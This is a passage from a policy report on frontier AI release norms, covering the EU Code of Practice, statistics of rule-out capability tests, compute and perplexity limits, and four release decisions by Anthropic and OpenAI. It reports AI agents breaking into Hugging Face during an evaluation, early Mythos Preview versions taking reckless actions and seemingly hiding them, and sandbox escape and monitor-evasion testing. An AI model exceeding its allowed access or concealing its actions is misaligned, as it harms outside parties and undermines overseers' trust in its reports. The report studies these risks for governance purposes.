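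*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports Amodei's point by calling the use of thresholds in AI policy "nascent". As of January 2025, most AI-specific thresholds in public policy were based on the number of computing operations used to train a model, with thresholds of 10^26 in a US executive order and 10^25 in the EU's AI Act. That number is at best a rough guide to what a model can do.

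Abdu and Jacobs read Amodei's testimony as a case for delaying regulation, but the words they quote are milder. Amodei asked for funding for measurement so that a testing and auditing regime would work. He could ask for this and still want the regime soon.

The developers' reply justifies letting them write the first tests, but not letting them decide alone how much danger is acceptable. A biologist can measure how much a model helps a novice grow a virus. How much help is too much depends on what risks the public is willing to take, and neither the biologist nor the developer has special authority on that. The claim that nobody else is ready has also weakened with time. METR, which is not a developer, proposed the idea of safety frameworks, and in July 2025 the EU completed a code that covers some of the same topics.

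### How the EU drafted its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting those duties. Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to encourage and facilitate such codes, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains.

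The AI Office called for participants in July 2024. The European Commission reported that a consultation drew almost 430 submissions and that nearly 1,000 people joined the opening online meeting on 30 September. They included model developers, companies that build on the models, civil-society groups and academics. Four working groups then covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and companies' internal risk management. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office chaired the groups and wrote the drafts. Participants commented on the text but, unlike members of the Forest Stewardship Council, did not vote on it in chambers.

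Participants had to comment quickly. The chairs published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in mid-November and asked in its opening statement for written feedback by noon on 28 November. The European Commission counted 354 submissions. The chairs also took questions and ran polls in the working groups. By the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they wrote that they needed more time for consultation and deliberation. The original plan was to finish in April 2025. The Commission received the final text in July (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

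The European Commission also invited developers to special workshops with the chairs so that they could contribute to the text at each stage, and the first draft drew on one of these workshops. In the third round, the chairs planned to invite civil-society organisations as well. The extra access is defensible because developers have to carry out the rules and know what is practical, but it also gave the regulated companies more opportunities to persuade the chairs than most of their critics had.

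Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code that summer. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### Five questions to ask of a norm

The same five questions, applied here to Anthropic's threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons and to the EU Code, can help a reader judge any release norm.

| Question | Anthropic's weapons threshold | EU Code of Practice |
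|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | Anthropic | Independent experts whom the AI Office appointed |
| Whom did the writers consult? | Anthropic chose | Nearly 1,000 participants, with extra workshops for developers |
| Who may change it? | Anthropic | The AI Office encourages and facilitates reviews; no developer can rewrite it alone |
| Do rivals accept it? | Several use similar thresholds in different words | Most leading US developers signed, with Meta the main exception |
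| Did the people exposed to the risk have a say? | Not through any required procedure | Indirectly, through governments and civil-society groups |

Anthropic's rivals accept its threshold less fully than they appear to, because developers measure the danger from different baselines. In the policies that METR compared, OpenAI asked how much a model helps a novice relative to the tools available in 2021, while Meta asked how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. A new model that gives novices far more help than anything available in 2021, but no more than other current chatbots, could cross OpenAI's threshold, while Meta could argue that it did not cross Meta's. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that a company can exploit such differences to justify how fast or how widely it releases a model, while claiming to be about as careful as its competitors.

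Anthropic's authorship weakens the threshold as a rule for other companies but not for Anthropic, which can hardly call a rule illegitimate after writing it and inviting the public to rely on it. However, Anthropic can rewrite the threshold, so a critic who cites it against a release today cannot count on it applying to next year's model.

The Code had a much more open drafting process, but it leaves the most important choice to the companies. Measure 4.1 requires each signatory to define its own measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The drafting process therefore gives authority to the requirement to set measurable levels, but not to the levels a company chooses. A company that defended lax levels by pointing out that it had followed the Code would be borrowing authority in the way Abdu and Jacobs describe.

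For both norms, the question about people exposed to the risk is the hardest to answer well. Stelling and colleagues graded frameworks partly on whether the company had consulted the public or regulators about acceptable risk, and at least one scored zero. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates developers' voluntary commitments as "failing" on legitimacy, because no democratic body authorised them and the companies define safety, test themselves and interpret the results. That judgement applies a democratic standard, and Bernstein cautions that people also accept rules for other reasons, including the expertise behind them. But expertise is a weak reason to accept a limit on someone else's risk of dying in an epidemic. The EU at least gave its member states and civil-society groups a chance to object. An epidemic would spread just as easily outside the EU, but people there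 had at most international observers to speak for them.

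## Turning a norm into a test a model can pass or fail

The EU Code requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, and Anthropic's weapons safeguards apply once a model "significantly" helps someone make a weapon. Neither rule can bar a release option until somebody decides what to measure and which result counts as a failure. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, pointed out in a call for proposals that if-then commitments rely on accurate evaluations, and warned that evaluations were "not on track" for that role.

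### From a feared harm to a score

Getting from a worry to a verdict takes six steps. For biological weapons they might run as follows:

1. The feared harm is that someone deliberately starts an epidemic.
2. The capability that would enable it is guiding a person with no specialist training through the laboratory work.
3. The threshold, in words, is that the model helps such a person "significantly".
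4. The tasks that stand in for the capability are questions about why a laboratory procedure failed.
5. The score that triggers action is half of the questions.
6. The margin is ten points, because some users will get better results from the model than the testers did.

Developers can test only for harms they have thought of. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. A list of what customers might do with a released model would not have included this, because the damage came before any release. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for a duty to notify the victims when a model breaks into another organisation's systems during development or evaluation.

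The capability may be only part of what the harm requires. A novice with perfect instructions still has to buy DNA and keep cultures alive, so a high score on written questions can overstate the danger. The danger also depends on defences outside the model. Lehane backs a California bill that would make gene-synthesis companies follow federal screening standards. If that screening works, the same score means less risk than before.

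Words such as "significantly" don't specify an amount, so developers interpret them differently, as OpenAI and Meta did when they set baselines for biological help. The problem is worse for AI research. One of Anthropic's tests for automated research is whether AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. Applying it requires an estimate of how fast the field would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe.

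No responsible developer will ask volunteers to grow a dangerous virus, so testers need substitute tasks. Cybench tests hacking with puzzles from security competitions, and RE-Bench tests AI research with open-ended engineering problems in machine learning. A model could do well on the Cybench puzzles but badly in real attacks, because a real company's network has no answer key and may have staff who notice an intruder. Underestimating a model is more dangerous, and this could happen if a model fails a puzzle because testers stopped it after an hour, when a real attacker would let it run for a week.

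The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry body that leading developers set up, describes a test called a threat simulation. Novices work through a simulated version of the main steps towards a biological weapon, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises the success rate. This approximates the feared harm more closely than any written exam, but it takes far longer and requires human participants.

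The score that triggers action is a choice, and 50% has no special status. A model that solves a hacking task on only 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts (1 − 0.9^20). An attacker who can see which attempt worked needs only one success. Retrying is much harder in biology, where each failure can take weeks and use up materials, so a different response can be appropriate for the same percentage.

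The margin covers elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of a model. Better prompts, tools and scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a job in steps) can raise a score without changing the model. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) therefore made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on Cybench, RE-Bench and a benchmark of software repairs. The right margin also depends on how the model is released. A developer knows roughly what tools its own staff have, but if it publishes the weights, outsiders can retrain the model and attach tools invented later, and the developer can't withdraw it.

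### Rule-out tests and the number of tasks

Most safety frameworks put the burden of proof on the developer. A rule-out test is meant to show that a model is below a threshold, and if it doesn't, the developer treats the model as though it had crossed the threshold. This is because a missing filter could contribute to an epidemic, while an unnecessary one inconveniences some biologists.

Suppose that a developer will act if a model can solve 50% of a certain kind of hacking task. Testers try it on 40 tasks and it solves 16, or 40%. That looks like a pass, but the 40 tasks are only a sample of those the testers might have set, and another 40 could have given a different score. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which underlying success rates fit the result. Its upper bound is:

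(p + z²/2n + z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of tasks solved, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 16 of 40 tasks solved, the upper bound is (0.400 + 0.048 + 0.159) ÷ 1.096, or about 55%. Subtracting the square-root term, 0.159, instead of adding it gives the lower bound, about 26%. This range includes the 50% trigger, so the developer cannot rule out the capability.

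If the testers write more tasks and the same model solves 160 of 400, its score is still 40%, but the upper bound falls to about 45% and the model passes. If a model that fails must run behind a filter on the developer's computers, the first result would bar open weights and the second would not.

The developer then accounts for elicitation. It estimates that a skilled user could add ten percentage points to the score, which raises the upper bound from 45% to 55%, so the model fails again. To pass with this allowance, the model could solve at most 140 of the 400 tasks, or 35%. The allowance changes the result as much as the other 360 tasks did, and it is usually much harder to justify because it estimates what somebody else might manage later.

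Small tests produce many unclear results. With 40 tasks and no allowance, a model passes only if it solves 13 or fewer. If the burden of proof were reversed, the developer would have to act only when the lower bound was above 50%, which would require the model to solve at least 27. A score from 14 to 26 leaves it unclear whether the model is above or below the trigger, and a model with any of these scores fails a rule-out test.

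More tasks help only if they are really different. If testers make 400 puzzles by changing the names and numbers in 40 originals, the 400 carry little more information than the 40. The formula would still give a narrow interval, because it assumes that every task is independent. It also assumes that the tasks resemble the real danger, which the calculation can't establish.

In biology, tests now commonly fail to rule out a dangerous capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making weapons. The models had become good enough at the substitute tasks that the tests could no longer show they were unable to provide such help, though the companies had not shown that they could.

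### When benchmarks stop clearing models

A benchmark saturates when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating. Companies have largely stopped reporting MMLU results.

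A rule-out test stops being useful earlier than that. If the trigger is 50% and every new model scores 80%, the test can't rule out danger in any of them. It doesn't show that they are dangerous either, since the real task may be much harder than the test. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that developers, who justify releases partly by citing upper bounds on risk, may soon have no benchmarks that can provide them. It suggests testing models on unsolved problems, such as the open questions in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. These would be harder to saturate, but a model that can't solve an open math problem might still be able to help a novice make a toxin.

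Another response is to combine many benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index based on item response theory, which some school exams also use. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the scores. If one model has scores on benchmarks A and B, and another has scores on B and C, their results on B link all three benchmarks to one scale. The index can therefore keep rising when older benchmarks saturate, as long as someone keeps adding harder ones. It shows whether one model is generally more capable than another, but applying a rule about weapons requires knowing whether either model can do one particular dangerous thing.

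Developers then turn to trials with people, which avoid the ceiling but are still subject to sampling error. If 4 of 40 novices in a threat simulation succeed without the model and 8 of 40 succeed with it, the success rate doubles from 10% to 20%. But a 95% interval for the difference runs from about 6 points worse to 26 points better, so the trial cannot show that the model helps and cannot rule out that it helps a great deal. A larger trial would narrow the interval, but recruiting 400 novices takes much more work than writing 400 puzzles.

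For AI research, the replacement is often expert judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR, where they work, instead examined internal company evidence of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about how to combine it.

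Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal and publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind them, whereas anyone can check what follows from 16 out of 40.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. For a public AI product, the main claim might be that selling access will not significantly raise the risk of a biological attack. Three claims could support it: the filter stops nearly all dangerous requests, the company quickly bans people who keep trying, and thieves cannot copy the weights. Each needs its own evidence. If a reviewer discovers that testers tried to fool the filter only in English,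 the argument is incomplete, even though no benchmark score has changed.

Here the developer argues that people won't be able to use the ability to do harm, whereas a rule-out test is meant to show that the model lacks the ability. The argument has to match the release option. A case based on filters and bans doesn't support releasing open weights, and a case for internal use has to address what the model might do to the company's own systems.

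In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI developers will struggle to match aviation's rigour, because models develop new and complex behaviour at each level of ability. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different protections for each stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and defences against misuse and misalignment for external deployment.

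A safety case has no pass mark, so two competent reviewers can read the same one and disagree about whether it is good enough. At present, the company that wants to release the model usually writes the safety case and also makes that decision. A numerical limit leaves less room for judgment, which helps explain why developers spent late 2026 arguing about which number several of them could share.

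### Training compute as a trigger

| Measure | What it counts | When the developer knows it | Main weakness as a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | Roughly, before training starts | Better algorithms get more ability from the same amount |
| Task benchmarks | Tasks solved, or an index that combines many tests | After training | Scores saturate and depend on elicitation |
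| Perplexity | Error in predicting unseen text | During and after pretraining | Misses abilities that later training adds |

Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before building it, and nobody has to agree on what "dangerous" means. The usual thresholds are 10^26 operations in American rules and 10^25 in the EU's AI Act.

The higher figure now misses much of what it was meant to catch. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier forward, used fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's further remark that many used "considerably less" and adds that the count covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. One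 reply to the post suggests that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10^26 operations.

If a law requires a safety report for every model above 10^26 operations, most of a leading developer's models for the year need no report. Anthropic did not have to look for a loophole, because its improved algorithms needed less computing power for the same ability. The same number of operations therefore produced a more capable model than it did when lawmakers chose the threshold.

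IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who similarly said that relying only on a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported California's Senate Bill 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. The company expects the lower threshold to affect it more than it affects most rivals, because it believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible than one that would mainly affect competitors.

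Lowering the line tenfold would help only temporarily, however. If developers doubled their efficiency every six months, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in about 20 months, and lawmakers would have to lower the line again. Compute still works as a simple first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. But a model below the line may be small and harmless, or it may just be efficient, so being below the line doesn't rule out danger.

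Some plans for international agreements depend on monitoring the large computing clusters that can train frontier models. In a post, backslashN also worries that if much smaller clusters are enough, inspectors would have many more sites to find.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

A language model first learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text, a stage called pretraining. If the model gives the correct token a probability q, its error on that token is −log q. Its average error over unseen text is its log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, and raising e to that number gives its perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

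In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using perplexity, a measure of prediction error, to help decide when developers should stop. In 2019, a researcher could joke that a small improvement in GPT-2's perplexity must be what made it dangerous. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), argues that intelligence comes from learning to predict data and that most techniques for improving a model merely harness it. On this view, prediction error measures something more basic than performance on any collection of tasks. Pachocki wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and to use it in shared safety standards.

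He began by publishing OpenAI's own figures. He acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main ones:

| Model or range | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's test data |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
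| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68–0.70 |

Developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. This promise would apply earlier than the commitments in most safety frameworks, because a developer that may not train a model past the limit has no such model to use internally, share with partners, sell or publish.

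The figures suggest a limit could begin to matter quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's results for 13 models and estimated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the first rate and less than five months at the second. The acceleration may be partly an artefact, a concern that the philosopher Toby Ord raised. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also notes that OpenAI admitted the test set is small.

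Comparing models from different companies is harder. OpenAI took its test data from its own code, which rivals don't have, but *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. Models also divide text into tokens differently. A model that uses longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so its average error per token can be higher even if it predicts the text equally well. Measuring error per character removes much of this problem.

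Perplexity rewards caution as well as accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. In a made-up test of ten tokens, model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 nine times and 0.0001 once. Model B gives it 0.6 eight times and 0.3 twice, both times giving a wrong answer a higher probability. A is right more often, 90% against 80%, but its log-perplexity is worse, 1.02 against 0.65, because of its one confident mistake. The proof does not show that this happens often with frontier models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has remained a remarkably good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

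The most serious objection comes from what happens after pretraining. Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and setting out the drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the comparison that Kaplan drew from OpenAI's figures, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

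| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Much of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning, which barely affects pretraining loss. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

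According to Faisal, Kaplan concluded that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. This makes perplexity alone a very poor basis for a release decision. A low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, so it can trigger extra scrutiny. But a high loss cannot show that a model is safe, because later training may have added a dangerous ability. A test that rules out such abilities needs an upper limit on what the model can do, which loss doesn't provide. A cap could also push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which, as Lorica notes, has its own alignment problems.

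According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki anticipated some of this and named four difficulties: comparing companies, connecting perplexity to evaluations people can act on, accounting for progress outside pretraining, and not knowing how low perplexity can go. They add that companies could manipulate the measure, and could stockpile better algorithms while a limit held and then advance very quickly once it lapsed. They still favour the proposal because an imperfect shared limit would slow development and developers could improve it later. That is a reasonable case for using perplexity to slow training, where an imperfect limit may still be useful, but it does little to help a manager decide whether the public can safely use a finished model.

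Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already offered data on the third measure, including how much of the company's research is done by AI. Kaplan's proposal covers more of the danger than perplexity does, but it brings back the problems of saturation, elicitation and disputed expert judgement.

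On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed perplexity as one part of a wider plan. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026), a Canadian education researcher, quotes its two principles: "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and proof of sufficient safeguards before developers pass each threshold. To Downes, this amounts to having no limits at all. That seems too harsh, since a limit that moves only after a developer passes a real test would still hold back anyone who failed it. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI has specified neither the first cutoff nor the evidence that would satisfy its first check, which concerns how well people can monitor a model. Larsen and colleagues add that Pachocki names nobody to judge the results. Until developers settle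 these points, the proposal rules out no release option.

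## Which options remained: four release decisions worked through

While developers argue over a shared limit, each still decides what to release under its own rules. Four times between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic or OpenAI publicly explained why it was restricting or delaying a model. Comparing those explanations with the rules then in force can show which release options a rule removed and which the company gave up for other reasons.

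### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

In the spring of 2025 Anthropic had two new models ready, Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. In principle it could have chosen any of the four release options for either, but its Responsible Scaling Policy, then at version 2.2, attached conditions to them. Anthropic had released every earlier model under ASL-2, a baseline that included training the model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and guarding the weights against opportunistic thieves. The stricter ASL-3 protections add classifiers and are meant to guard the weights against sophisticated criminals.

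The threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained that it had to apply the higher standard if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic therefore needed a test that could rule out this ability.

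It tested several versions of each model from different points in training, including "helpful-only" versions that had not been trained to refuse, and counted the best score any version achieved. One test was a trial in which, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric. The trial measured planning rather than laboratory skill, and the groups were too small to measure a moderate difference precisely.

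The results were mixed. Anthropic reported in the models' system card that Opus 4 did better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tasks about acquiring viruses and behaved more worryingly when experts tried to draw out dangerous help. Several outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. But both new models made "critical errors" that would have stopped many users from succeeding in the real world, according to The Stack's account of the card, and Opus 4 could not consistently complete computational biology tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that most publicly described multiple-choice tests of risky biology had rapidly saturated, with models clearly beating human experts, so written exams could not resolve the uncertainty.

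Anthropic could not clearly rule out the need for ASL-3 protections on Opus 4, but it did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4. Sonnet 4 had improved less, and Anthropic judged that it could stay at ASL-2.

The rule thus barred a public release of Opus 4 with the old safeguards. It also barred open weights, which Anthropic was unlikely to release anyway because it sells access to its models. Anthropic chose a public product with the new safeguards.

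Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company built these protections. Staff sorted possible uses of the model into prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable, generated artificial examples of each, and trained classifiers on them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, though the threshold covered more than that. To protect the model's weights, the company limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The weights are so large that stealing them over a slow connection would take a long time, during which staff might notice.

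Anthropic reran its biology prompts with the safeguards on, and they blocked every harmful answer. This is a weak test because the prompts were single, openly dangerous requests. A determined attacker would look for a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. Anthropic's paid bug-hunters and other testers found a few jailbreaks that might work, and the company said it had identified effective fixes.

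By Anthropic's own account, its policy required ASL-3 until the company had shown that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, and it had not shown this. Anthropic called the decision "precautionary" and wrote that its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution, which makes the decision sound more voluntary than it was.

But Opus 4 would have received stronger protections after almost any test result. After launching Sonnet 3.7 in February, Anthropic had already resolved to put them on its next most advanced model, whether or not it had found them necessary. The tests mattered more for Sonnet 4, because Anthropic could use the lighter protections only if it showed that the model was well below the threshold. For Opus 4, the rule had its main effect months earlier, when Anthropic saw the threshold approaching and started building classifiers. If it had waited for the results, it would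 have had no classifiers ready in May and would have had to postpone the public product.

### Claude Mythos Preview, February to April 2026

Early tests of Claude Mythos Preview worried Anthropic enough that it restricted internal use of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that staff spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour before they let colleagues use it widely, in case it damaged the company's systems. Anthropic had never done this before. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February.

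Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on the same day. Anthropic released a small update, version 3.1, on 2 April, and that version applied when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already had the same four thresholds in version 3.1 as in version 3.4, none of which covers hacking. The system card for Opus 4 had at least listed cybersecurity among the areas where the policy required tests before a release.

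Hacking was where Mythos Preview had advanced most alarmingly:

| Test | Result for Mythos Preview | Comparison or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 35 puzzles from security competitions | Solved every puzzle on all ten attempts | Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative |
| CyberGym, 1,507 known flaws in open-source software | Reproduced 83% | Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced 67% |
| Simulated attack on a corporate network | Completed it | An expert would need more than ten hours |
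| Simulated industrial control system | Did not complete it | The model might have gone further with a larger budget |
| Escape from a well-configured, up-to-date sandbox | Found no new way out | Sandboxes with known flaws were easy for it |

Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and five attempts to turn each into an exploit, a working method of attack. In earlier work, Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably, but nearly all its successes used the same two bugs, so the 250 attempts provide much less evidence than 250 independent results would. The test also left out some of the browser's defences. More worryingly, with little human guidance, the model found and exploited zero-days, flaws that a program's makers do not know about, in current versions of major operating systems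 and web browsers.

None of this triggered a rule. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model had reached the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and applied its classifiers. It judged the model below the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research, though it was less confident about automated research than for any earlier model. The company wrote that catastrophic risk from novel weapons would remain low "even if we were to release the model for general availability".

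Anthropic's policy therefore allowed it to release Mythos Preview as a public product with weapons classifiers. The company decided not to, and wrote in a system card footnote that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", so Mythos Preview is not evidence that the policy stopped a release.

Anthropic instead offered the model to chosen partners through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that maintain important software, on terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work. It relied on vetting these partners rather than filtering their requests. Anthropic monitored conversations for hacking misuse but did not block them, because a defender often has to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. For a general release, it planned to block prohibited uses and many of the riskier borderline ones.

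The plan resembles an old custom in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the software's makers and gives them time to fix it before telling everyone else. That custom may have influenced Anthropic more than any AI norm did, though the company did not say so.

The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, compared the decision with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI acted from general caution about a model whose effects it could not predict. Anthropic worried specifically that any paying customer could use Mythos Preview to find ways to attack essentially all the software in use. The comparison is fair about motives, but OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 on the first day, while Anthropic released no version of Mythos Preview to the public. No threshold determined either company's decision.

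The policy constrained internal use very little. In its later assessment of the model's risks, Anthropic describes the model as "used heavily within Anthropic" for coding, data generation and other work. Some early internal versions took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, seemed to hide that they had done so. A one-day review was evidently too short to find such behaviour. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that Anthropic published its analysis of the model's risks too late. Whether it did depends partly on when the model counts as publicly deployed. Even if the post is right, the duty to publish an analysis would not have barred internal use or access for partners.

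### OpenAI's Astra, August and September 2026

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had a written threshold for hacking. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached that conclusion the night before. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its previous models no higher than "High", one level below Critical.

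OpenAI's rules for a Critical model were in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, which was still in force as far as the company's public statements show. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company was rewriting it in August, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, but it still used the 2025 definition of Critical in August and September.

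| Question | Rule in the 2025 framework | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Can development continue? | Not until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | Paused the work that failed new security rules and continued the rest |
| Can OpenAI release the model? | Yes, once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Decided by 1 September that they did |
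| Must OpenAI revise the framework first? | It "expect[s]" to do so before any model becomes Critical | Had not finished the revision |
| Can OpenAI relax its safeguards because of a rival? | Only if it says so publicly, overall risk does not meaningfully rise and its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's | Based its case on its own safeguards |

So the framework did not forbid the release of a Critical model. Fortune (2025) reported that before the April 2025 update, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Under the newer rule, release depends on how good the safeguards are. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own leaders, assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

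The framework was stricter about development, calling for a "halt", but OpenAI did not fully halt work on Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold, while some training and evaluation that met the new security rules continued.

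OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The order to halt applies to a model that meets the threshold, and in August the company had only failed to rule out that its model did. The order also applies only until OpenAI has "specified" suitable safeguards, which it was doing. But a developer that takes its rule-out tests seriously treats an uncertain model as a dangerous one, and would have stopped everything. The framework does not define a Critical standard, so only OpenAI could say when it had specified one.

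Some of the slowdown came from a separate incident, not involving Astra, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In response, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. A company with no capability thresholds might have done the same after such an embarrassing failure. Because of the Astra finding, OpenAI monitored every use of Astra with tools from 7 August, including uses outside training and testing. It estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

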